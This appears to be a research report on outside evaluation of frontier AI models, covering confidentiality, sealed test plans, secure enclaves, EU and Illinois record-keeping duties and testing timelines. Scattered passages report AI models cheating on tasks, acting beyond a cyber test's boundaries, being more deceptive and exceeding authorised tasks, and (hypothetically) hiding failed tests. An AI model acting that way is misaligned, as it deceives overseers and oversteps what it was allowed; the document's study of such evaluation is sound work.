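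Neither organisation says how many hours this takes, but much of it is a fixed cost. If one-to-one training takes two hours, training 30 people takes 120 hours of staff time, counting the trainer's, but only once. Choosing a code name, copying the code and setting permissions for a new model might take an hour or two. (These figures are illustrative.)

The larger problem may be that secrecy limits who can help an evaluator. If two people have 40 hours of flagged transcripts to read, a colleague with a free day can't help until someone adds them to the access list. The person best placed to question a surprising result may not be allowed to know about it. Planning early helps a little, because senior staff can criticise a test plan that doesn't name the model.

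Secrecy also makes work for developers. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use, including accounts that expire automatically, encrypted file transfers and supervised rooms for reading documents. Setting these up requires experienced staff, whom a company may lack or need elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation, and following a common standard so that the two sides have less to negotiate.

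An early collaboration between METR and Anthropic shows what can take up time. Anthropic said the work required "significant science and engineering support" from its side. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, who was apparently familiar with the project, recalled that Anthropic was overhauling its systems at the time, which made it hard to keep the model running with proper access controls. The contacts at both organisations also kept changing. A coordinator could have helped with the changing contacts by providing continuity, but could not have solved the access problem. The comment is one person's memory of an early pilot, and both organisations have had years of practice since.

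### When the developer can block a conclusion

Evaluators usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that limits what they can reveal. METR did all its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under such agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

METR now publishes reports, but OpenAI had to approve the one on GPT-5.6 Sol, as it did for GPT-5. In a note on its independence, METR says they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property but would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on information that was public by then.

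OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

That right could matter a lot, because METR relied on OpenAI for some of its most important evidence, including the benchmark scores it used when its own time-horizon estimates proved unreliable. METR also found OpenAI's ability to catch serious misalignment reassuring, partly because of internal incidents that OpenAI had told it about. If similar evidence had pointed to a serious danger, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion for as long as the evidence was confidential. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this.

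Readers can judge a redacted report better if they know what kind of material is missing. METR's Lucas Sato listed the cuts to its GPT-5 report in an online comment after publication: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report that METR had sent OpenAI. Sato added that the cuts did not affect the report's conclusions or tone.

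Such a list takes a few minutes to write. An evaluator could ask that every contract include the right to publish one and to disclose in it that the developer blocked a conclusion. Lawyers would have to negotiate the clause once with each developer. Without it, readers might not be able to tell that a report's main finding had been removed.

Evaluators can also speed up legal review by marking which claims in a draft depend on confidential evidence, so that a lawyer can go straight to them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, tries to mark such claims for its readers. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

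### Who should keep the log?

Outside evaluators usually send their questions to a model on the developer's servers, so the developer could read and store them all. UK AISI has asked for non-logging guarantees, which are promises not to record an evaluator's tests. Such guarantees seem to conflict with the demand for a complete audit trail.

The conflict between secrecy and documentation is smaller than it looks, because the evaluator can keep a full log even if the developer keeps none. But then there is no second copy, so if the evaluator deleted 40 runs with unwelcome results, there might be no other evidence that they happened.

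A developer could count requests without storing their content, and probably needs the count for billing. If an evaluator reports 1,600 runs and the developer's count suggests 2,400, someone can ask about the other 800. The evaluator's own tags should show whether they were ordinary debugging.

Developers also have good reasons to watch what evaluators do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with the growing abilities of recent models. A developer that records nothing is less likely to notice such an incident and can contribute less to the investigation.

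Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. They write P for the information that each side wants to keep private and R for the information that it requires from the other. M stands for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The problem is mutual when both of these overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The developer and the evaluator may each need information that the other wants to keep private. For example, the developer wants to keep its training data private, but the evaluator may need it to tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. The developer also wants to check that the evaluator is following the agreed rules, but watching the tests would reveal the questions.

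Bucknall and colleagues argue that researchers have thought much more about the developer's privacy than the evaluator's. A developer that sees the questions could train on them, even by accident. One that knows only the scoring method could still improve the score without making the model safer. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars used clues such as speed and steering-wheel position to recognise an official emissions test. An AI developer wouldn't need such clues, since it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

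Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google DeepMind say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that no-logging arrangements and contracts have "long kept external test prompts confidential". That may well be true, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator can verify it. The people who run ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their most secret set away from OpenAI's servers.

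A contractual promise is the cheapest protection, and it is probably enough for questions that an evaluator can readily replace, but it is weaker for a test that took a year to build or that contains classified material. Evaluators also have little power to demand more, because most outside testing is voluntary and a developer can withdraw.

Some secrecy makes the test worse. After reading an early METR audit, Anthropic staff realised that they could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but would rather have developers give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators spend time rediscovering things the company already knew. Spending that time is reasonable in a month-long evaluation, but an evaluator with three days may do better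 to share its methods and keep only the questions secret.

*Auditor in a box* proposes a compromise called "ZDR-lite", after zero data retention, the usual name for a no-logging policy. An AI model running on secure hardware would monitor the evaluator's activity for agreed-upon dangers, and the evaluator could verify that the developer wasn't monitoring for anything else.

### How to seal a plan

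An evaluator can use a hash to prove when it wrote a plan without showing the plan to anyone. A hash is the same kind of short code that can protect finished logs against later changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to recover a file from its code, or to make two different files with the same code.

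The procedure has five steps:

1. Staff finish the plan and save it as a plain text file.
2. A computer generates a long random value, and staff add it to the end of the file.
3. They compute the hash of the whole file.
4. Before they receive the model, they publish the hash somewhere that records a date they can't change.
5. After the model's release, they publish the plan and the random value. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare.

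A long random value in the file stops a competitor from working out the plan from its hash. Suppose an evaluator always uses the same template and changes only the model's name, the rule on cheating and the pass mark. With 20 plausible models, three rules and 100 pass marks, there are 6,000 possible plans. Without the random value, a competitor could hash all of them on a laptop in less than a second and see which one matched.

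A matching hash proves that this exact file existed when the hash was published, but not that staff followed the plan or that they hadn't already seen results. Readers also need the date of first access, which the developer can confirm.

The method fails if an evaluator seals several plans and reveals only one. Before testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a dishonest evaluator could seal a separate plan for each of METR's three ways of counting cheating, which gave very different time horizons. It could then open only the plan that gives the answer it wants. That plan would pass every check, because the date would be right, the code would match and staff would have done what the plan required.

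To prevent this, an evaluator can name a single public page for all its hashes and promise to open every one by a stated date. Readers would ignore any hash that appeared elsewhere, and they could see if one on the page had not been opened by then. This works only if readers check the page, but that takes only a minute or two.

The timing of a hash can reveal a secret. Competitors who see one posted may guess that a new model is about to arrive, and METR treats the dates of its evaluations as confidential. The evaluator could avoid this by posting a hash every Monday. In a week without new plans, the sealed file would contain only the words "no new plans" and a random value.

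Once the page is written, sealing a plan might take ten minutes. The most likely failures are that staff lose the random value or that a program changes a single character when someone saves the file again. In either case, the hashes will never match. Staff can put hazardous details in a separate file with its own hash and show that file only to a government institute.

### What to leave out of the public report

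Some information needs to stay secret only for a limited time. The name of an unreleased model is secret only until the company announces it, and a jailbreak becomes much less dangerous once the developer has fixed it. An embargo, which keeps a record private until a set date or event, suits both cases. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, suggests that evaluators could share a model's specific weaknesses more widely after a fix or after a set period, such as 12 months.

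An embargo takes almost no work to set up, though someone has to remember the date and check that the file is now safe to publish. It doesn't suit instructions for making a weapon, which are still dangerous a year later, or questions the evaluator wants to reuse.

An evaluator can publish a redacted report and keep a full private one. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute argues for this kind of selective disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's industry department, ISED. It says evaluators should be as open as possible by default and always explain the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest.

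The institute would let them withhold hazardous data, techniques for attacking a model and test questions that might end up in training data. They should describe how they built and validated a hazardous dataset instead of publishing it, and perhaps include harmless invented examples. The institute thinks holding back only a few test questions is not enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate many similar questions for training. It favours withholding a large proportion but leaves the exact amount open.

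How much to withhold also depends on the reader. The public needs enough to understand the result, a government institute may need the sensitive methods, and the developer needs the details of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator may therefore have to produce two or three versions. At five minutes per page, an expert would need about four hours to remove hazardous details from a 50-page report, and a second expert should check the result. Staff can save much of this time by putting sensitive material in a separate annex as they write.

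The Frontier Model Forum would divide information about biological tests in a similar way. It would publish the research question, the general method, the limitations and one example question, with details such as the name of a virus removed. It would share detailed methods only with trusted experts, and specific weaknesses only with people who need to know them to reduce the risk.

Many of the Forum's experts wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had brought out a model's abilities, but there was no consensus, so the Forum would restrict the details to trusted experts. It suggests that evaluators could publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation. This would give attackers very little help, and readers could see whether a low score followed an afternoon of work or a month.

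More seriously, the Forum's rules can depend on the result. It advises evaluators not to name a model if they find a weakness that could greatly increase biological risks. That is sensible, but if evaluators name models mainly when the results are reassuring, the public record will be more reassuring than the full one. Evaluators could reduce this bias by writing the disclosure rule into the plan and always publishing a notice that a test took place. Some experts told the Forum that a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability should come with more evidence than other claims. Developers also have the most reason to publicise such claims.

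### Are secure enclaves ready?

A secure enclave can stop a developer from seeing the evaluator's questions during a test, which redacting the report afterward can't do. The enclave is a protected area of a computer where even the computer's owner can't read the data. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the evaluator supplies encrypted questions. Both sides approve the code before it runs, and the hardware produces a signed proof that the enclave is running that code.

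In August 2026, Google DeepMind used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with several partners, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the evaluators' prompts or the responses.

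Earlier claims about this technology were too optimistic. OpenMined now says that a 2024 trial with UK AISI and Anthropic missed the central milestone. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and public test questions, so neither side had anything to protect. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) had presented it as a real-world use and said the tools had reached a new level of maturity.

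MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* summarises the technical report on the 2026 trial, in which both sides had real secrets. The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing cost, according to NVIDIA's measurements of its own chips, so a ten-hour test would take less than half an hour longer. The report attributes the main expense to "procedural overhead and human coordination" for legal agreements and code review. Google's security, legal and engineering staff all took part, but neither OpenMined nor MINT Research says how many hours they spent.

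Code review is slow because the code contains secrets too, including how the developer runs the model and how the evaluator grades the answers. Engineers break the code into small pieces and hide the sensitive ones. A program then checks that the hidden pieces use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Doing this for all of Flash-Lite's code was too much work, so AVERI agreed to a test in which some code was neither inspected nor restricted. Google's own services also signed and verified the proof of what code was running, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent.

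Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and it fitted on a single chip. Larger models need many chips working together, and the project's engineers name support for this as their next milestone. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes another prototype built for the same purpose, so the idea doesn't depend on one piece of software. But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought such tools still had to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies could use them reliably at scale.

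| Method | What it protects best | Set-up | Work for each model | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed plan | A plan, until the model's release | A public page and a written procedure | Minutes | Ready, with free standard tools |
| Embargo | Secrets that expire | A date and someone responsible for it | A short check before publication | Ready |
| Redacted public report, full private report | Lasting hazards and reusable questions | Rules on who may see what | Hours of expert editing, plus legal review | Already in use |
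| Secure enclave | Test questions and model weights during the test | Legal agreements, code review and engineering | Probably a new review if the code changes | Trials on small models |

An evaluator who gets eight days with a new model has no time to set up an enclave. A developer and an evaluator who test together regularly could build one in advance and reuse it if the new model runs on similar code. Even then, an enclave is best suited to a fixed set of questions, because elicitation often means changing the tools around a model several times a day, and both sides would presumably have to agree again to any change in the approved code.

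An enclave also doesn't determine what the public will learn. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

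## Do record-keeping duties delay a release?

Record-keeping duties probably don't delay a release by much. Laws and codes on frontier AI now cover many of the records described so far, but a developer can finish most of those records after its model comes out. The documents due by release day mostly contain results and reasons the company needs anyway to decide whether to release the model.

### What has to be ready on release day?

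The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act is binding, and companies can comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models have applied to new releases since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later.

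The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with severe risks, commits a company that signs it to giving the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The report describes the tests, how the company scored them, how staff elicited the model's abilities and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For 20 tests, that is at least 100 samples, which a script can pick from saved logs in minutes. The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them, so the company's staff don't have to spend days removing trade secrets.

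A company can still release a model if its full report is late. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify accepting the risks, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to go ahead. The detailed test descriptions can come later, in the full report.

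The code is stricter about changes to a model that is on the market. If a company deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier safety reasoning, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before it releases the change. A company that made such changes monthly would have to do this each month, although it could reuse the parts of the old assessment that still applied.

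Other records required by the EU are not tied to the release date. Companies must keep a detailed description of their tests for at least 10 years after the model reaches the market, and information about serious incidents for at least five. They must also record their key safety decisions, but they can leave this material scattered across their files and compile it if the AI Office asks.

In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, system cards, risk assessments and incident reporting among the obligations that the California, New York and EU rules share. The Illinois law is the newest of the three. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and its first provisions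 take effect on January 1, 2027.

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It does not cover equally capable models trained below that threshold. Developers must publish a transparency report for each covered model before or at release. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

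All of this can go in the system card, so the law doesn't require a separate document. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count as deploying it, so starting those tests early doesn't bring the deadline forward.

From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, California and New York have no equivalent. The audit covers the company's compliance rather than one model's behaviour, so the company can schedule it well away from a launch.

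| Duty | Deadline | Could it hold up a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU safety framework | Two weeks before the model reaches the market | Only if the company has none, since one framework covers many models |
| EU Model Report | Release day, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Rarely |
| EU records of tests and decisions | When the AI Office asks | No |
| Illinois company disclosure statement | Yearly, from January 2027 | Only if it has lapsed |
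| Illinois transparency report | Release day | Yes, but a system card is enough |
| Illinois compliance audit | Yearly, from January 2028 | No |
| Illinois redacted audit report | 30 days after the company receives the audit | No |

The Illinois disclosure statement is the only form in the table that a large developer needs before it may operate a frontier model in the state. It lists the company's offices, main owners and contact people, and does not cover the model's performance.

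In Illinois, a company that fails to publish a required document faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that just passes the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fine alone gives it little reason to postpone a valuable model. But the law also penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Lawyers therefore have a reason to read a system card closely before it is published, and their review could well delay the release.

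### How much work does an auditor's request add?

When the law already requires a record, an auditor who asks for the same record adds little work. Suppose a developer spends half an hour on each of ten tests describing how its staff elicited the model's abilities. The EU report requires these descriptions, so the developer has to spend those five hours anyway. If an outside auditor also wants them, the developer might need another hour to remove secrets and send the file. The request has cost one hour, though a company that objected to it might count six. (The hours are illustrative.)

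The same reasoning applies across the American states. Wilson Sonsini says Illinois's core obligations closely track those in California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as nationwide. A developer with a reporting system for one state can probably adapt it for another, and most of the system's cost is fixed.

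The argument is weaker for the records that methodologists most want, because the laws mainly ask for descriptions of finished work.

| Record | What the EU code already requires | What an auditor's request would add |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, scoring and elicitation | A description of each in the Model Report | Removing secrets, then sending a copy |
| Transcripts | Five random samples per test, or more if the AI Office asks | A larger sample and a check for hazardous content |
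| Reasons for key decisions | Keeping track of them, with no need to collect them in one place | Dated notes, written at the time |
| Preregistered plan | Not part of the Model Report | Writing the plan |
| Outside evaluator's own logs | The developer may not store the test runs without the evaluator's permission | Nothing for the developer, since the evaluator keeps them |

If a company compiles its reasons only when a regulator asks, it may do so a year after the results came in, when the staff involved know which decisions turned out well. An auditor who wants dated notes is therefore asking for more than the law requires, though each note takes only a couple of minutes to write.

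The duties also fall on developers, so they save a non-profit evaluator no time in writing its methods section unless the developer shares what it has already written. The EU code encourages some sharing. The Model Report must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, and the developer can arrange for the evaluators to send that information directly to the AI Office.

### What does the 20-day norm require?

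Spending 20 business days on testing could delay a release far more than any of the EU code's paperwork. The code gives that period only as an example of what is suitable for most risks and methods. The 20 days cover the time evaluators need to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results.

It is therefore unclear how many of the 20 days an evaluator should have with the model. An evaluator who spent eight business days preparing tests, eight running them and four analysing the results would use all 20, but might have access to the model for only eight. A developer could argue that this satisfies the code. Charnock and colleagues read the norm as a period of access before release, which is more useful to evaluators but would require much more from developers.

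A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. It also doesn't need them if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search, so a developer that starts looking only when the model is ready could lose four weeks before any testing begins.

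Evaluators have their own version of the norm. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a group of independent evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside testing. According to miclchen, it describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for assessing substantially novel systems. This wording is narrower than the EU's and probably more sensible, since rerunning old tests takes much less time than inventing new ones.

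AEF-1 requires only modest record-keeping. To follow the standard, which it helped write, SecureBio commits to reporting which versions of a model it tested, how long it had access, and whether too little access or time is likely to have affected its judgement of the risk. Developers see the report in advance and can identify confidential business information, but may not remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

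Each of these disclosures takes a sentence or two, so they are hardly a reason to delay a release. They are also easy to forget. For example, SecureBio's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol tests left out how long the tests took.

### Are longer windows worth it?

Careful testing takes time that a short window may not provide. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* recommended that evaluators review samples for cheating, refusals and other distortions in every assessment. Its example is METR's test of GPT-5.4. The model's time horizon first appeared to be about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successful runs and discounted those that involved cheating. An evaluator without time for that review would have published a figure about twice as high.

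Some runs also take a long time, and extra staff can't shorten them. OpenAI cites a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. If a 10-million-token run took three hours, a 100-million-token run at the same speed would take 30 hours. An evaluator can start many runs at once, but each would still take that long, so an evaluator with three working days would have little chance to fix a fault and start again.

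Charnock and colleagues add that more time can reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, since evaluators can rerun tests and put surprising results in context. Developers also have reason to want fewer false alarms, because one could lead them to restrict a harmless model. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays the same, so that 20 days provide two and a half times as many expert hours as eight days. An evaluator with several models to test might instead spread the same hours over a longer period.

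The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, also says in a 2025 report on third-party assessments that holistic reviews work best with enough time for thorough analysis and for reviewers and developers to exchange comments. In these reviews, outsiders check whether the evidence supports a company's conclusion that its model is safe. Neither the Forum nor OpenAI recommends a number of days, so they support longer windows only indirectly. OpenAI's playbook also does not cover tests of misalignment and propensity.

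The first argument against longer windows is that they take more of the developer's staff time, because somebody has to keep the model running, answer questions and supervise access. If one engineer spends a quarter of each day on this, eight days of testing take two days of the engineer's time and 20 days take five. That is a modest amount of time for one evaluator, but five evaluators working separately for 20 days each could take up 25 days of staff time. Sharing a coordinator would save some of it.

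A late launch could cost much more. Suppose a developer has a nearly final model and needs ten more business days for its own tests and launch preparations. A 20-day outside evaluation that starts on the same day would delay the release by ten days. Starting the evaluation ten days earlier would avoid the delay, but the evaluators would have to begin on an earlier checkpoint. Later changes to the model could then make their first results outdated.

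The Forum describes a similar difficulty with replication, in which an outsider repeats the company's own tests to check the results. The outsider may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, and both are often hard to provide. Replication also takes a lot of time and computing power, so outsiders more often repeat only the tests whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold.

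The argument for more time is strongest when the model is a big advance or the tests are new. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint 20 business days before release, so four weeks is at least possible for a major model. For a small update, a few days with a prepared set of tests may be enough. A review of test methods doesn't need a longer window, because it can take place before anyone outside has access to the model. The Forum considers such a review most valuable early on, while the company can still improve its designs.

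### Has paperwork ever delayed a frontier model?

There seems to be no public case of a developer postponing a frontier model because its documentation was unfinished. This is weak evidence that documentation doesn't delay releases. Companies seldom announce a release date far in advance, so outsiders would probably never know if a model came out three days late because someone was still writing the system card.

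There is better evidence that documentation suffers when time is short than that it delays releases. Anthropic corrected its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after releasing the models, METR's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet came weeks after the launch, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo.

Test results can stop a release. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Keeping better or fewer records would not have made the model ready for release any sooner.

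OpenAI said more broadly in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This is harder to interpret, because a stricter requirement can mean more tests, a higher standard for passing them, extra work on safeguards or more approvals, and only some of the time these take goes into records. The statement therefore doesn't prove that paperwork slows releases, and the example of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that it never does.

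The two kinds of delay can be separated by estimating when the company would have released the model if it had run the same tests but written nothing down. If the tests finish on a Friday with good results, and staff complete the report and release the model the following Wednesday, paperwork has delayed the release by up to three working days. Suppose instead that on the Monday, while choosing transcripts for the report, someone notices that the model has been hiding failed tests, and the company spends four weeks retraining it. Those four weeks are due to the finding, and without the work on the report the company would have released a faulty model on time.

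Developers could easily measure how much record-keeping delays a release. For each release, they could record when the tests ended, when staff resolved the last safety problem, when managers approved the report, and what else the launch was waiting for. If staff resolved the last problem on June 3 and managers approved the report on June 5, paperwork can account for at most two days of delay, and less if the servers also weren't ready until June 5. Such records from ten releases would be better evidence than anything now public.

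### Will audits become box-ticking?

A more serious worry is that rules about records will produce complete files but poor tests. The yearly audit in Illinois shows how this could happen. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following a safety framework that the company wrote itself. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, but a company with good controls could still pass every year if undemanding thresholds made its tests too easy.

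The Frontier Model Forum identifies a related weakness in reviews based on documents. The documents describe how a company intends its safeguards to work, so a reviewer who only reads them may learn little about how the safeguards perform under attack.

The choice of auditor could make this worse. Illinois bars payments that depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still selects and pays its auditor, who may hope to be rehired the next year. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested having companies pay for audits without choosing who performs them. Illinois also lets developers protect their secrets by restricting an auditor's note-taking and copying, so the auditor may struggle to keep enough evidence to defend an unwelcome conclusion.

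A record-keeping requirement can be written so that it is hard to meet without doing the work. A ticked box labelled "transcripts reviewed for cheating" gives a reader almost no information. OpenAI's playbook instead calls for an account of how evaluators looked for cheating and how the confirmed cases affected the score. For GPT-5.4, METR could show the effect with two numbers, a score of 13 hours before the review and about 6 hours after it. Writing these down takes no longer than ticking a box, but an evaluator who hadn't read the transcripts couldn't supply them. The EU's requirement for random samples works in a similar way, because a company that chose five flattering conversations would be breaking the rule.

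Standard forms are still useful for details that people forget, such as the model version or the dates of access. The open questions UK AISI lists from its discussions with other governments' experts include how flexible report templates should be and what evaluators should prioritise when money, people and time are limited.

Filling in a long form can take time that would be better spent on testing. In the time needed to complete the STREAM template for six tests, an evaluator could skim about 56 transcripts. If only one fits before the deadline, the evaluator should read the transcripts, because any warning about the model needs to come before the release.

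## Which records can be made in three days, a week or four weeks?

A team that has three days with a model can keep the records that nobody could honestly reconstruct later, and give up little testing to do it. With four weeks, it can finish almost all the records before the release. The hypothetical audit below uses illustrative numbers to show where the time goes.

Four people are testing a new model's hacking skill with 60 tasks they have used before. Before they get access to the model, they seal their plan and try out the tasks and the scanner on public models. Then they use separate practice tasks to look for the best prompts. Finally, they run each of the 60 tasks five times, producing 300 transcripts.

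| Person-days spent on | 3 working days | 5 working days | 20 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Elicitation | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Running the tests | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Reading transcripts | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Checking | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Writing | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 20 | 80 |

With three days, the team has to start the final runs by the middle of Tuesday and let them finish overnight. If someone finds a broken task on Wednesday, the team has no night left to rerun it. With five days, the team can start the final runs on Wednesday, read transcripts on Thursday and rerun any faulty tasks on Thursday night. The extra night for reruns may help more than the extra staff hours.

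At ten minutes per transcript, the team can read 96 of the 300 transcripts in the three-day audit and 192 in the five-day one. In 20 days it can read 720, which is enough to cover every transcript from tests of both an early checkpoint and the final model, plus 120 practice runs.

The team has 40 hours for elicitation and running tests in the three-day audit, 72 in the five-day audit and 336 in the 20-day audit. The percentages below show the time each record takes relative to those hours. "Later" means the team finishes the record after the release, because making it sooner would displace too much testing.

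| Record | Hours | 3 days | 5 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed plan and automatic logs | Almost none | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Dated notes on changes and excluded runs | Half an hour a day | 4%, kept | 3%, kept | 3%, kept |
| Short statement of the audit's limits | 2 | 5%, kept | 3%, kept | 1%, kept |
| Second person's recalculation of the main result | 4 | 10%, kept | 6%, kept | 1%, kept |
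| Reading 36 unflagged transcripts to check the scanner | 6 | 15%, later | 8%, kept | 2%, kept |
| Reporting template, reusing old answers | 3.5 | 9%, later | 5%, later | 1%, kept |
| Redacted public version | 8 | 20%, later | 11%, later | 2%, kept |
| Methods section that an outsider can follow | 16 | 40%, later | 22%, later | 5%, kept |

Making all these records before the deadline would take the three-day team 41 hours, slightly more than it has for testing. The records it keeps take seven and a half hours. In the 20-day audit, the full set takes about 50 hours, or 15% of the testing time.

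Postponing the rest means that the public gets only a short statement and a result on release day, and outsiders have to wait for the methods. The three-day team also publishes before it knows how much cheating its scanner missed, so it may have to correct the score.

### If the tests no longer work

The schedules depend on having tests that still work. If the new model passes half of the 60 tasks so easily that they no longer measure anything, replacing those 30 at a day and a half each would take 45 person-days, more than twice the person-days available in the five-day schedule.

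A team with 20 days could do the rebuild, but would have only 35 person-days left. If it cut everything else back, it might have 16 person-days for elicitation and running tests, instead of 42. Record-keeping would take slightly longer than without the rebuild, because staff would have to fill in the reporting template from scratch, and would equal 43% of the time spent on elicitation and running tests. That percentage is closer to the figure for a one-week evaluation with working tests than for a four-week one.

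Even then, the new tasks would have no human baselines. Timing three experts on each of 30 eight-hour tasks would take 720 hours, or 90 person-days, which is more than the team has in total. The team could hire contractors, but would still have to find them and check their work.

A team with three or five days should run the tasks that are still hard enough to test the model and report that the others were too easy. That result shows that the model is at least as capable as the old tests could measure. Trying the tasks on the newest public model a month earlier would give the team time to replace some of the easy ones.

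### What should a hurried team do first?

Published advice on priorities consistently recommends starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more intensive ones only when the results justify it. UK AISI does this with three tiers of testing. Tier 1 consists of automated tests, and UK AISI has little confidence that they reveal the most a model can do. Tier 2 adds elicitation tailored to the model, new attack methods and some expert probing. UK AISI uses it to reach meaningful conclusions when Tier 1 suggests that a model has advanced in a worrying area. Tier 3 is for large jumps in ability or concerning Tier 2 results. It adds full expert testing and can include studies of how much the model helps people with a task, compared with tools such as internet search.

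According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) recommends settling before the first test which decision the work will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step. Evaluators then start with light tests, look more closely if they see a signal, and state the limitations clearly in their report.

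*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar answer from EU law, which requires a regulator's demands to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is suitable if it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk, necessary if no equally informative test would burden the developer less, and balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit.

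They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest. It shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw, so success is only weak evidence of danger. But a model that fails with that much help is unlikely to succeed without it. BountyBench is closer to real security work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most to run. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, and the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

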